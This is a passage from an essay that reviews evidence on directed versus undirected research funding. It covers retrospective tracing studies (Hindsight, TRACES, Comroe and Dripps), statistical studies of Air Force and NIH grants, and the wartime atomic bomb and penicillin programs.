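The same five inventions look more mission-oriented when researchers trace them back over a shorter period. The exact numbers depend on how we treat development, which usually comes last. If ten of the 30 events were development and all ten fell in the last decade, the share for mission-oriented research and development together would rise from 30 percent over the whole history to 52 percent over the last 20 years and 63 percent over the last ten. For research alone, the mission-oriented share would rise from 22 percent to 37 percent and 42 percent over the same periods.

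In *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, a review written at the Office of Naval Research, Kostoff (1995) attributes Hindsight's low estimate of basic research's contribution to the short period the study looked back over. Mission-oriented research events peak about one decade before an innovation and non-mission events about three decades before it, and analysts may sometimes have to go back eight or nine decades to find the critical early work.

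But the window explains only part of the disagreement. Sherwin and Isenson found that nearly 95 percent of events were defense-motivated. Going from 30 to 47 percent closes about a quarter of the gap, and even the 63 percent in the most favorable calculation closes only about half.

Much of the remaining difference between the two projects' results probably comes from what each team chose to trace. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they didn't count any science that both versions relied on, such as Newton's laws in the case of the first and second Minuteman missiles. The TRACES researchers picked new products and stopped counting once each was introduced, so they missed the years of engineering that usually follow. The two projects also defined their categories differently. Hindsight's teams counted the development of a new material as technology, while each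 TRACES team classified its own events without detailed rules and could have called the same work non-mission research.

On this reading, the first version of an invention draws heavily on curiosity-driven research, and later versions draw mostly on directed engineering. This is plausible and would fit the idea that directing research works better on mature problems, but two studies with different rules and different inventions can't confirm it.

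In 2004 the Army's head of science and technology asked for an update of Hindsight. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarizes the result, which covers 134 events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. As in the original, most of the events came late in development. Lyons and colleagues warn against concluding that basic research hardly mattered, because they chose to count only improvements over the previous system. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back through solid-state physics to quantum theory and found critical events at every stage.

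Lyons and colleagues disagreed with the original study on one point. They found that basic research had directly supplied the foundations of the weapons, usually well before the program began. The earlier teams had thought that science mainly helped by explaining effects engineers were already using, and that engineers got most of their science from handbooks. Some of the basic research was aimed at a military problem from the start. Work on a new armor-piercing tank round, for example, began with basic research on propellant chemistry and on how metals behave under very rapid deformation. Stokes would have put this work in Pasteur's quadrant, but a count that treats "basic" and "directed" as opposites has no category for it.

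### The disputed figures from medicine

In 1976, the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to advances in heart and lung medicine. They identified the articles essential to each advance and found that 41 percent reported research that was not clinically oriented at the time. They also classed 62 percent of the key articles as basic research.

The gap between these two percentages means that at least 21 percent of the articles were both basic and clinically oriented, even if every article without a clinical aim was basic. That is about a third of the basic research. So 62 percent is the share of the work that was basic, and the share that came from scientists with no medical purpose was smaller.

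In 1987 Richard Smith called Comroe and Dripps's 1976 study "unscientific" and asked for bigger and better studies. Grant, Green and Mason responded to this call in *From Bedside to Bench* (2003). They thought a new study was worthwhile because people were still citing Comroe and Dripps, sometimes only implicitly, to argue for more spending on basic biomedical research. British research councils had raised their spending on basic research of all kinds from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, although Grant and colleagues don't claim that the 1976 paper was directly responsible.

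Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the method on the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". In their replacement method, a panel of experts chose five of the most important advances through a Delphi survey, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. Grant and colleagues then used publication databases to describe the research behind each advance. With a time lag of about 17 years, they could describe only 2 to 21 percent of that research as basic.

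This seriously weakens the 62 percent figure as a basis for policy, but the evidence for the replacement figure is also too weak. Grant and colleagues caution against making too much of it. It rests on five advances in one specialty, which is not the one Comroe and Dripps studied. The lag of 17 years is also fairly short. In the TRACES histories, 70 percent of non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so medical advances may owe more to older basic research.

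### What tracing leaves out

All these studies started from successes and traced them back to the research behind them. Suppose a government funds 900 directed projects and 100 undirected ones, and 10 percent of each kind lead to something useful. An analyst who traces the successes will find 90 directed projects and 10 undirected ones. Directed research will look nine times as productive, even though both kinds of project were equally likely to succeed.

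Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues, the consultants who ran a pilot for Hindsight, acknowledge in *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (1965) that they had no control sample of failed or unused research. According to Kostoff, analysts prefer to trace backward from successes because hardly anyone keeps the records needed to follow research forward, and because sponsors have little interest in research that may have gone nowhere. The National Cancer Institute later improved on the method by adding control sets of papers to a study of advances in cancer research. Patent-citation studies of medical grants go further by starting from the grants.

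A simple count also gives a transistor the same weight as a minor component. The pilot covered 87 events in six weapons, of which 11, about an eighth, were classed as research. The consultants thought only two of the several hundred ideas they had examined were major breakthroughs: the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube, which led to advances in the study of fast-moving gases. Both were research events. Two cases are too few to support an estimate, but they show how much research's share could change if analysts weighted events by importance.

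The weights are hard to choose, though. Bastress and colleagues describe a torpedo whose guidance system could search for targets at a high rate. This was useful only because the torpedo was fast, and its speed depended on several innovations in the fuel and motor. Those innovations made new demands on the propeller, noise reduction and signal processing. If any of these innovations had failed, the others would have been worth much less, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

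The 0.3 percent also excludes knowledge that had already reached the textbooks. The consultants found that innovators usually didn't know which basic knowledge they had used or who had discovered it. Hindsight's teams noticed the same thing. The engineers they interviewed had learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering suggests that this is a major way undirected research becomes useful.

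The agencies that paid for these studies also had an interest in the results. The Defense Department's study found that defense research was productive, and the National Science Foundation's study found that inventions depend on non-mission research, which the foundation funds. Lyons and colleagues write that the original Hindsight "appears to be a justification" of how the department did research and development. Their own study, made for the Army, found that Army laboratories had played a vital role and recommended maintaining them. Researchers could get these results without falsifying anything, because they had to choose the inventions, the starting date and the categories. The TRACES arithmetic shows how much the starting date alone can change the answer.

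Even a perfect tracing would show only the route that research took. Crystal chemists helped make ferrites possible decades before anyone wanted a computer memory. Engineers who needed such a memory might have discovered the same chemistry by looking for it, or they might not have known where to look. Hindsight's final report favors the second possibility for the transistor, calling it unlikely that people who wanted a smaller and tougher amplifier, but knew no wave mechanics, could have invented the device.

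In a follow-up to TRACES, another team studied ten innovations and gave much of the credit to "technical entrepreneurs", people who saw a need and pushed an idea through. Kostoff uses the study to argue more generally that these people sped up innovation but could never get ahead of the available knowledge, and that many others could have used that knowledge once it existed. If so, a mission can bring forward an invention when the knowledge it needs already exists, but can do little before then.

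The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An invention can't succeed until the knowledge it needs exists, so a study of successful inventions will always find that knowledge. It will leave out entrepreneurs who started too early and failed. People working on a mission also don't have to wait for others to supply the knowledge. More than half of the events behind the Minuteman II missile took place after its development had begun.

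## Statistical comparisons of research funding

Economists have followed everyone who applied for a grant, or everyone who received one, including the many whose work led nowhere, instead of tracing successes backward. Most of this evidence comes from the US Air Force and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), because both have run open and specified calls at the same time.

### Open and specified calls at the Air Force

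The American government's Small Business Innovation Research program pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force used to describe exactly what it wanted from them, such as a durable, affordable coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began running open calls, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of call. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program. Both kinds of call used the same review process, in which several evaluators independently scored the technology, the team and the commercial prospects. The Air Force then funded applications in order of total score until the money ran out.

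Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in later success at the cutoff between winning and losing. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, since better firms are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway. Suppose a call has money for 100 awards. The firms ranked 100th and 101st are probably about equally good, but only one of them gets an award. If firms just above the cutoff go on to do much better than firms just below it, the award is the likely reason. The researchers also included firms further from the cutoff, but gave them less weight and fitted a separate straight line on each side to allow for the effect of rank.

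The method would fail if evaluators could raise a favored firm above the cutoff. Firms did not cluster just above it, and none of the 11 characteristics checked, such as earlier patents and contracts, jumped there. The evaluators also scored separately and disagreed a lot, which would have made it hard for any one of them to control the result.

The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chances of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points.

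| Outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Repeat awards from the program | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Open awards raised a firm's chances of getting a military contract, venture capital or a patent, while specified awards raised only its chances of winning more awards from the same program. Open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months for specified awards.

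The negative estimates for specified awards are too uncertain to show that these awards did harm. For military contracts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −24 to +7 points, so the main sample can't rule out a modest benefit either. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003 gives a much narrower interval, from about −4.5 to +0.5 points. Specified awards seem to have done little or nothing to bring firms into regular military contracting.

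The estimates for open awards have a different weakness. The sample includes 328 specified calls but only six open ones, all with the same wording, so the estimates describe a single program in its first two years. Standard formulas can also exaggerate certainty when there are so few calls. As a check, the researchers took only the firms within two places of the cutoff and calculated how often chance alone would produce such a large gap between the two kinds of award. It would do so about 7 percent of the time for military contracts, 1 percent for patents and less than 0.1 percent for venture capital.

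### Better calls or different applicants

The cutoff makes winners and losers comparable within each call, but the applicants to open calls still differ from the applicants to specified ones. About 10 percent of the firms in open calls already had venture capital, against 2 percent in specified calls, and more of them came from places like Silicon Valley. Such firms may know how to make more of an award. If so, the Air Force could have achieved similar gains by keeping its specified calls and recruiting more of these firms to apply.

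Howell and colleagues tested whether startups explained the gap between open and specified awards. Adjusting for each firm's age, size and field of technology hardly changed the results. When they split the sample by age, the gap in military contracts was larger among older firms (29 points) than younger ones (16 points), the opposite of what we would expect if startups explained it. For venture capital, however, the gap was 22 points among younger firms and almost zero among older ones.

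A second test covered only specified calls, some of which were less specific than others. The researchers used software to measure how much the proposals for each call differed from one another, and treated the third of calls with the most varied proposals as the less specific ones. Winning one of these raised a firm's chances of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning one of the others, or 5.8 points more after adjusting for the firm's characteristics. The difference for military contracts was smaller and less certain. An advantage of this test is that the same program ran all the calls. However, the variety of proposals is only an indirect measure of how specific a call was, because even a broadly worded call might attract similar proposals in an established field.

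The third and most convincing test covers 507 firms that had applied to specified calls before 2018 and later applied to open ones. Among these firms, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 16 percentage points and of a patent by 11, while specified awards had almost no effect. The estimated effect of an open award on the chance of raising venture capital was about 6 points, but it was no longer clearly different from zero after adjustments.

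Differences between applicants probably don't explain the results for contracts and patents, but they may explain much of the result for venture capital. The study's worst-case calculation, which allows for unmeasured differences, would roughly halve the gap between the two kinds of award for both contracts and venture capital.

Howell had earlier found large benefits from the same kind of small-business award at the US Department of Energy. The department also specifies topics, but they are broad. One in 2022 covered solar hardware and software in general. The contrast suggests that the Air Force's calls defined the product too narrowly, although the department also had fewer repeat winners, which could be part of the explanation. Many missions are closer to the department's calls, since they set a goal and leave the product open.

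### What an open award paid for

A first-stage open award paid for a report on whether the firm's technology could be useful to the Air Force. One winner, Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, received $50,000 in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is very little time to develop a new technology, so the award seems to have helped the Air Force find a supplier that already had something to sell.

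Howell and colleagues explain their results similarly. They think the open calls let firms show the Air Force technologies that it didn't know about or didn't know it could use, and that winners could then show investors they had a large potential customer. This is evidence against the assumption, in the model by Aghion and colleagues, that the manager always knows which line of work is useful. The Air Force apparently didn't, even though it was buying products for its own use.

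The program pays for applied work, though, and firms in the open calls wanted to sell to the military rather than follow their curiosity. The Air Force judged their proposals by the same criteria as proposals in the other calls. It let these firms choose the problem and method, but kept the other two of the four decisions that separate the two modes of research. The comparison is therefore between a mission-oriented funder that specifies the product and the same funder asking for suggestions.

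*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the team's summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open calls may suit technologies that are modular, cheap for newcomers to enter and useful to civilians. That would leave out problems where all the parts have to work together, such as designing a nuclear submarine. Policymakers have expanded open calls ahead of the evidence on this point. The Air Force has been aiming to spend 80 percent of its small-business research budget on them, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with a small-business research program to run at least one open call a year.

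### The small-business lobby's objections

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC) wants the 80 percent to go to specified calls instead. It objected to an earlier draft of the study, which had somewhat different figures. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the council lobbies for small technology firms and Rathje works for the Air Force.

The council's main statistical complaint was that firms with venture capital tend to raise more of it, with or without an award. It asked the researchers to adjust for earlier investment. In the final version, they adjusted for earlier investment, contracts and patents, and the gap in venture capital between open and specified awards rose slightly, from 12.4 to 13.6 points.

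The council also pointed out that firms in the specified calls had more than twice the rate of later military contracts, 32 percent against 15 percent in the draft. This is true but doesn't contradict the study, because those rates include firms that didn't win an award as well as firms that did. If firms just below the cutoff get contracts about as often as firms just above it, the award didn't cause the contracts.

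The council's objections to the measures of success are better. It argues that the military needs working equipment, and that neither venture capital nor patents show that the military got any. It also warns that patents reveal the technology to rival countries. The council thinks a better test is whether a military program later spends its own money on the technology that an award helped develop. Howell and colleagues count any sizable contract with the same firm, even if it is for a different technology. They may also miss some successes of specified calls. If a small firm's coating reaches an aircraft through a subcontract from the manufacturer, it probably won't appear as a military contract with that firm.

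By the council's figures, follow-on contracts rose from $391 million in fiscal year 2018 to $855 million in 2020, then fell by a third in the first nine months of 2021 compared with the same months a year earlier. The council blames the open calls, which began in 2018. However, it also argues that awards made between 2017 and 2019 had not had time to mature. If so, the fall in 2021 is weak evidence about the open calls. Lack of time is a fair objection for open awards, but it doesn't explain the results for specified ones. Firms that won specified awards between 2003 and 2016 had at least six years to show results, and Howell and colleagues still find no benefit for them, except in winning more awards.

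### Patient funding for biologists

While the Air Force study varied who chose the topic, another well-known comparison varied how long researchers could work before they had to show results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked at biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation whose terms resemble the contract that best encourages exploration in Manso's model. The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. NIH grants at the time had shorter review cycles and defined deliverables, and were hard to renew after a project failed.

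Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators before the appointments. They estimated that an appointment led to 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more among the top 1 percent by citations. It also led to 35 percent more "flops", which they defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. They took the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the investigators took more risks.

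The increase in flops is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because publishing 39 percent more papers and 35 percent more flops leaves the share of flops about the same. But the share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about two-fifths.

The blog Nintil argues in detail that the 96 percent estimate is too high. The scientists the institute chose already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group before their appointments, and the committee interviewed candidates as well as reading their publication records. The statistical model that Azoulay and colleagues used to imitate the committee's choices explains only 16 percent of the variation in who got an appointment.

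This could make an appointment that has no effect appear to have a large one. Suppose stars write two highly cited papers every five years on average, while other good scientists write one. The committee can recognize a star in an interview and appoints one who has just written two such papers. A statistician who sees only publication records matches this star with another scientist who has also just written two, but who may be an ordinary good scientist after a lucky spell. Over the next five years the star writes two more and the other scientist writes one, so the appointment appears to have doubled the star's output. Nintil notes that the comparison group's output of top papers did decline after the appointments, as this explanation would predict.

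The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Azoulay and colleagues get 96 percent with one of their two main methods and 43 percent with the other, and they acknowledge that the first is more easily biased if the two groups were already following different trends. They also found that the investigators moved to newer topics, as measured by the keywords on their papers, but Nintil puts the difference at about 0.027 years, or ten days.

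An appointment also brings money, currently about $1 million a year by Nintil's estimate. The investigators' NIH funding fell from 1.35 times the comparison group's to 0.82 times, which partly offset the new money, but the study can't cleanly separate the effect of patience from that of a larger budget. Patient funding may well help, and 43 percent would still be a very large effect, but nobody has tested this by assigning such appointments at random.

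The NIH has its own version, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for five years. In an evaluation of 35 winners, which Nintil reviews, 94 experts rated the winners' papers about as highly as those of Howard Hughes investigators, and above those of the award's finalists and of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most comparisons, more total citations. A funder might still prefer the Pioneer awards if it wants a few outstanding papers more than the most citations per dollar.

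An earlier evaluation also looked at applicants who didn't get the award. About 80 percent pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24 percent pursued all of it. This rare evidence on rejected applicants suggests that much of what a prestigious award appears to produce would have happened without it.

Scientists in both groups of the Howard Hughes comparison proposed their own topics, so the results don't directly test directed research, although people often cite them in arguments against it. The groups differed in how long the scientists had, how free they were to change course and what happened if they failed.

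More recent work suggests that ordinary grants discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Azoulay and Greenblatt examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 of the NIH's standard research grants. They measured risk in several ways, including whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work or stood apart from others in the field. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants less often, and the penalty was larger for new investigators and in newer areas of research. These are associations, and reviewers may have had good reasons that the data don't record. Still, the prospect of losing a renewal may discourage scientists from leaving familiar topics, even when they are formally free to choose any topic.

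### Targeted and untargeted grants at the NIH

The NIH also issues specified calls, known as requests for applications, when its officials or Congress want work on a particular problem. These calls produced 2 percent of its grants in 1985 and more than 25 percent by 2015, so its records allow a much larger comparison than the Air Force's.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, followed 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. They found that 31 percent of the grants led to a paper that a private company's patent later cited. The figure was 35 percent for grants aimed at a disease and 30 percent for the rest. The two groups were eventually about equally likely to lead to a paper cited by a patent on an approved drug, although the grants without a disease target took longer to do so.

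However, scientists can propose disease-oriented research without anyone asking for it, so it is more relevant to compare specified calls with grants that investigators initiated. Li and colleagues found similar rates of patent citation for both, and slightly more links to approved drugs for the specified calls. The Air Force's specified awards, by contrast, achieved almost nothing. Its calls often described a finished product, while the NIH's usually name a disease or a problem.

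These are simple comparisons of averages, with no cutoff to make the two groups alike. Patents are also an imperfect record of influence, since companies cite papers partly for legal reasons. Li and colleagues count only papers that patents cite directly. If a paper on yeast leads to a paper on cancer, and a patent cites the second, the grant for the yeast work gets no credit. They also follow grants for at most 25 years. Both limits probably understate the influence of research not aimed at a disease, because such research tends to come early in the history of an invention. Li and colleagues conclude that basic research is nearly as productive as applied research, but they see little sign of the much larger benefits that defenders of basic research often promise.

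Defenders of curiosity-driven research have usually argued that discoveries come from unexpected directions. In 1946, the first director of the NIH's grants program opposed targeting on the grounds that the bypaths of research often lead to more important findings than the main roads. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how often NIH-funded research strays from the subject of its grant. The NIH sorts its grants into categories such as diseases and fields of research. Aslan and colleagues trained software on these labels and used it to categorize more than 1.2 million publications from about 91,000 grants. They called a publication's category unexpected if its grant lacked that category. For example, if a diabetes grant led to a paper on Alzheimer's disease, the Alzheimer's category would be unexpected.

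By this measure, 70 percent of the publications had at least one unexpected category. The share fell to 58 percent when the researchers merged overlapping categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". Some of the remaining unexpected categories must be labeling errors, since the software's labels did not always match the NIH's own. But when two experts classified 38 grants and papers by hand, they agreed with the software in 18 of the 19 cases where it had found an unexpected disease, so errors probably don't account for most of them.

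Research on diseases and patients led to papers in unexpected categories less often, as Bush would have expected. But grants from specified calls led to such papers more often than other grants did. This counts somewhat against the argument that targeting keeps researchers from following unexpected leads, although the difference was small and a paper in an unexpected category isn't necessarily important.

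One possible explanation is that scientists describe their existing interests in the language of the call, win the money and then drift back to their earlier work. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) makes this more plausible. Myers studied how scientists' responses to NIH calls for research on specified topics varied with the money on offer and the topic's distance from their earlier work. It took a large amount of money to get them to change topic even slightly. In terms of the model by Aghion and colleagues, directing research is expensive, at least when it is done by established scientists who have spent years building up knowledge and equipment in one area.

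Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost. This complicates the patent results, because if specified calls attract better scientists and their work leads to patents at about the same rate, the assigned topics may have held them back. But attracting good people to a neglected problem is often the purpose of a specified call. A field with few established researchers, as AI alignment was until recently, would have to pay to move nearly everyone it recruits from other topics, whether or not it directs them afterward.

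### Counting papers and contracts

All these studies measure papers, citations, patents or contracts. None measures whether anyone solved a hard problem, because such solutions are too rare to compare statistically. Suppose one in 10,000 investigator-initiated grants leads to the solution of a major problem, and grants from specified calls do so at twice that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 235,000 grants of each kind. Li and colleagues followed grants over 27 years, but only about 88,000 of them came from specified calls. Theirs is the largest data set in the field, and a study of even this data set could easily fail to detect a doubling, although a doubling would be an enormous achievement.

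The common outcomes may not rise and fall with the rare one, so they may be a poor substitute for it. A firm can patent a minor improvement, and a paper can collect citations because many people work on its subject. A researcher who spends ten years on one proof may have almost nothing to count until the end. A funder who relied on these statistics for such a problem would be using a proxy without knowing how good it was.

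The studies also compare awards one at a time, while the usual argument for a mission is about what many projects achieve together. Suppose a program needs 50 components that fit together, and a central office ensures that they do. A firm that loses the contract for one component easily finds other work, and another firm builds the component instead. A comparison of winners and losers at the cutoff would then find almost no effect from any of the 50 awards, even if the program succeeded and could not have done so without the central office. Measuring the office's contribution would require comparing whole programs, and there have been very few of these.

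## The atomic bomb and synthetic penicillin

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by Vannevar Bush, started research on both the atomic bomb and synthetic penicillin. Both efforts were urgent and attracted excellent scientists. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. That December, the government withdrew its support for penicillin synthesis because chemists still had no practical way to do it (Short 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). The two efforts shared a sponsor and a war, which makes them a better comparison than most pairs of programs, but the bomb cost about a hundred times as much.

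### How the wartime office chose its projects

OSRD spent about $536 million on more than 2,500 research contracts with universities, companies and other institutions. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, reconstruct how it managed them. Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time. By his account, most of the worthwhile weapons projects began with civilian specialists who had talked to officers about problems in the field.

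The contracts stated an objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. They ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. In Manso's model, short contracts discourage exploration, so researchers' willingness to explore would have depended heavily on whether they trusted that understanding.

The office backed several rival approaches when nobody knew which would work and time mattered more than money. In the search for malaria drugs, for example, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals. Soldiers ended up taking atabrine, a drug already on sale before the war, after the research showed it was safe and how to dose it. The best new compound, chloroquine, arrived too late. For radar, where the science was more advanced, the office concentrated the work in one large laboratory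 at MIT, which improved its equipment through successive versions.

### What physicists knew about the bomb by 1942

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. By 1939 physicists knew that this could become a chain reaction and that a bomb would need a critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which the reaction keeps growing. In November 1941 a committee of American scientists estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, mostly uranium-235, so the estimate was right, but the range was too wide to show how large the factories producing uranium-235 had to be.

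Nobody knew how to get even 2 kilograms. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers would have to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, or "pile". Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium fairly easily, but in early 1942 nobody had made enough of it to see.

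A team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942. According to Gross and Sampat, its pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Engineers therefore knew that to make that much in a year, they needed piles with 70,000 times the output. Many of the other open questions were also about quantities, such as how many neutrons plutonium releases when it splits. Although the theory was far from complete, physicists already knew from it what a solution would consist of.

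The government had increased its spending as this evidence came in. OSRD's predecessor signed its first fission contracts in the fall of 1940, but its leaders were divided over whether the work had any military use. In the spring of 1941 they asked physicists from outside the project to review the question. The reviewers recommended a much larger effort, but even then the budget was only a few hundred thousand dollars. The all-out program began in December 1941, after British and American results had made a bomb look feasible.

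### Parallel routes and the failure of the plutonium gun

By May 1942 researchers were working on five ways to produce the material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing it through porous barriers, or bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The other two made plutonium in piles that used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. The project's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before any had been shown to work. The methods relied on different physical processes, so they were less likely to fail together. During 1943 the project dropped the centrifuge and heavy-water methods.

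The Army took over OSRD's fission contracts on May 1, 1943, as part of the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. OSRD had spent about $19 million on fission research. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of the money went into building and running factories, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. By 1945 engineers were using the rival uranium enrichment methods in sequence, passing the material from one plant to the next for further enrichment.

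The most serious setback came at Los Alamos. Its scientists had planned to set off both uranium and plutonium bombs with a gun that fired one piece of material into another to form a critical mass. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The reactor plutonium contained more plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small explosion.

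In July 1944 the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned the plutonium gun. In August he reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it becomes critical. One new division worked on the explosives and another on the physics of the device. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion with a small group since 1943, when many colleagues doubted it could work. Less than a year after the reorganization, on July 16, 1945, the first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert.

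This is good evidence that a director can redirect research quickly. Oppenheimer could move hundreds of people to a new approach within weeks, which independent scientists would have found very hard to do. But that approach was available because a researcher had kept working on it while it was unpopular. Oppenheimer also had unusually good feedback, since a measurement on a small sample had ruled out the earlier design a year before anyone could have built it.

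However, promising physics didn't guarantee success. Germany's wartime uranium program started from much the same published discoveries as the Manhattan Project but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### Growing penicillin

Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford had purified penicillin from mold by 1940 but couldn't produce enough to test it properly. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part, while an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on getting more penicillin out of the mold.

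The researchers had a quick way to measure progress. Norman Heatley, another member of the Oxford group, had devised a test in which a sample of penicillin spreads from a small cylinder into a plate of bacteria. The stronger the sample, the wider the ring in which no bacteria grow. A technician could change the mold or its food and soon learn whether the yield had improved.

They made several improvements of this kind. *What's in a Name?*, a history of antibacterial drugs, credits a more productive species of mold, a syrupy by-product of corn processing that the mold grew well in, and fermentation in deep tanks. Companies already knew a good deal about growing mold in bulk. Pfizer had been making citric acid by deep fermentation since 1923, according to *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983). The table uses output figures from Gross and Sampat and the wartime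 rule of thumb that one patient needed about a million units.

| Date | US output per month | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million units | 40 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

Accounts of penicillin output in late 1943 disagree widely. Short gives nine billion units a week by October, while Gross and Sampat give 425 million a month for December. Nobody disputes that output grew overall, and the price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

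Companies in the program shared their production methods only grudgingly, according to *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022). Albert Elder, who coordinated the government's production program, later said that a free exchange of information would have sped up progress.

### Trying to synthesize it

OSRD's medical committee had expected synthesis to be the surer route to mass production. This was reasonable in 1941, because fermentation was expensive and gave low yields of impure penicillin, and chemists on both sides of the Atlantic were optimistic about synthesis. The committee was wrong, but this did little harm because it supported both routes.

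Supporting both synthesis and fermentation may have slowed fermentation. Gross and Sampat mention an allegation that companies were slow to invest in fermentation plants because a successful synthesis would have made the plants obsolete. The simple arithmetic of parallel attempts doesn't account for one attempt slowing another. But this effect can't have been decisive, since Swann notes that 13 companies built plants entirely at their own expense.

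Time's *Penicillin Synthesis* reports that a thousand chemists in 39 American and British laboratories worked on synthesizing penicillin during the war, at an estimated cost of $20 million. These figures are rough. Swann attributes the claim of at least a thousand chemists to John Sheehan, who later synthesized penicillin. The National Inventors Hall of Fame places all 39 laboratories in the United States, which is doubtful because the American contracts for synthesis went to only nine companies, two universities and an Agriculture Department laboratory. OSRD spent only about $0.4 million on these contracts, and several companies received no money.

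To synthesize a molecule, chemists need to know its structure and have reactions that will form each of its bonds. They had neither for penicillin when the wartime work began. In late 1943 Chain and Edward Abraham proposed that the molecule contained a beta-lactam, a ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. Chemists at Merck couldn't confirm this, and many others preferred a structure with a different ring, called an oxazolone. In 1945 Dorothy Hodgkin's X-ray work at Oxford showed that penicillin did contain the beta-lactam.

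By then chemists had made a little penicillin without understanding how. In January 1944 Merck reported that combining an oxazolone with penicillamine, a known fragment of the penicillin molecule, gave a product with some antibiotic activity. A group at Oxford got a similar result two months later. Nobody managed to turn these traces into a practical process.

The same test on bacteria could detect penicillin from fermentation or synthesis, so success was equally easy to recognize. But the test gave chemists much less guidance than it gave researchers working on fermentation. A better strain of mold showed up as a higher yield, whereas a failed synthesis could mean either that the chemists had the wrong structure or that they had the right one but their reaction had destroyed the penicillin. Even the partial success of 1944 may have been misleading, like the dead ends near the exit in Lehman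 and Stanley's mazes. A fast feedback loop therefore requires tests that both measure success and help researchers decide what to try next.

### Sheehan's synthesis

Sheehan worked at Merck from 1941 to 1946 and took part in the wartime penicillin program. He then moved to MIT. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame, his laboratory was the only one that kept working on the synthesis from 1948 to 1957. In March 1957 he announced the first rational synthesis of penicillin, in which he had planned each step and knew what it did.

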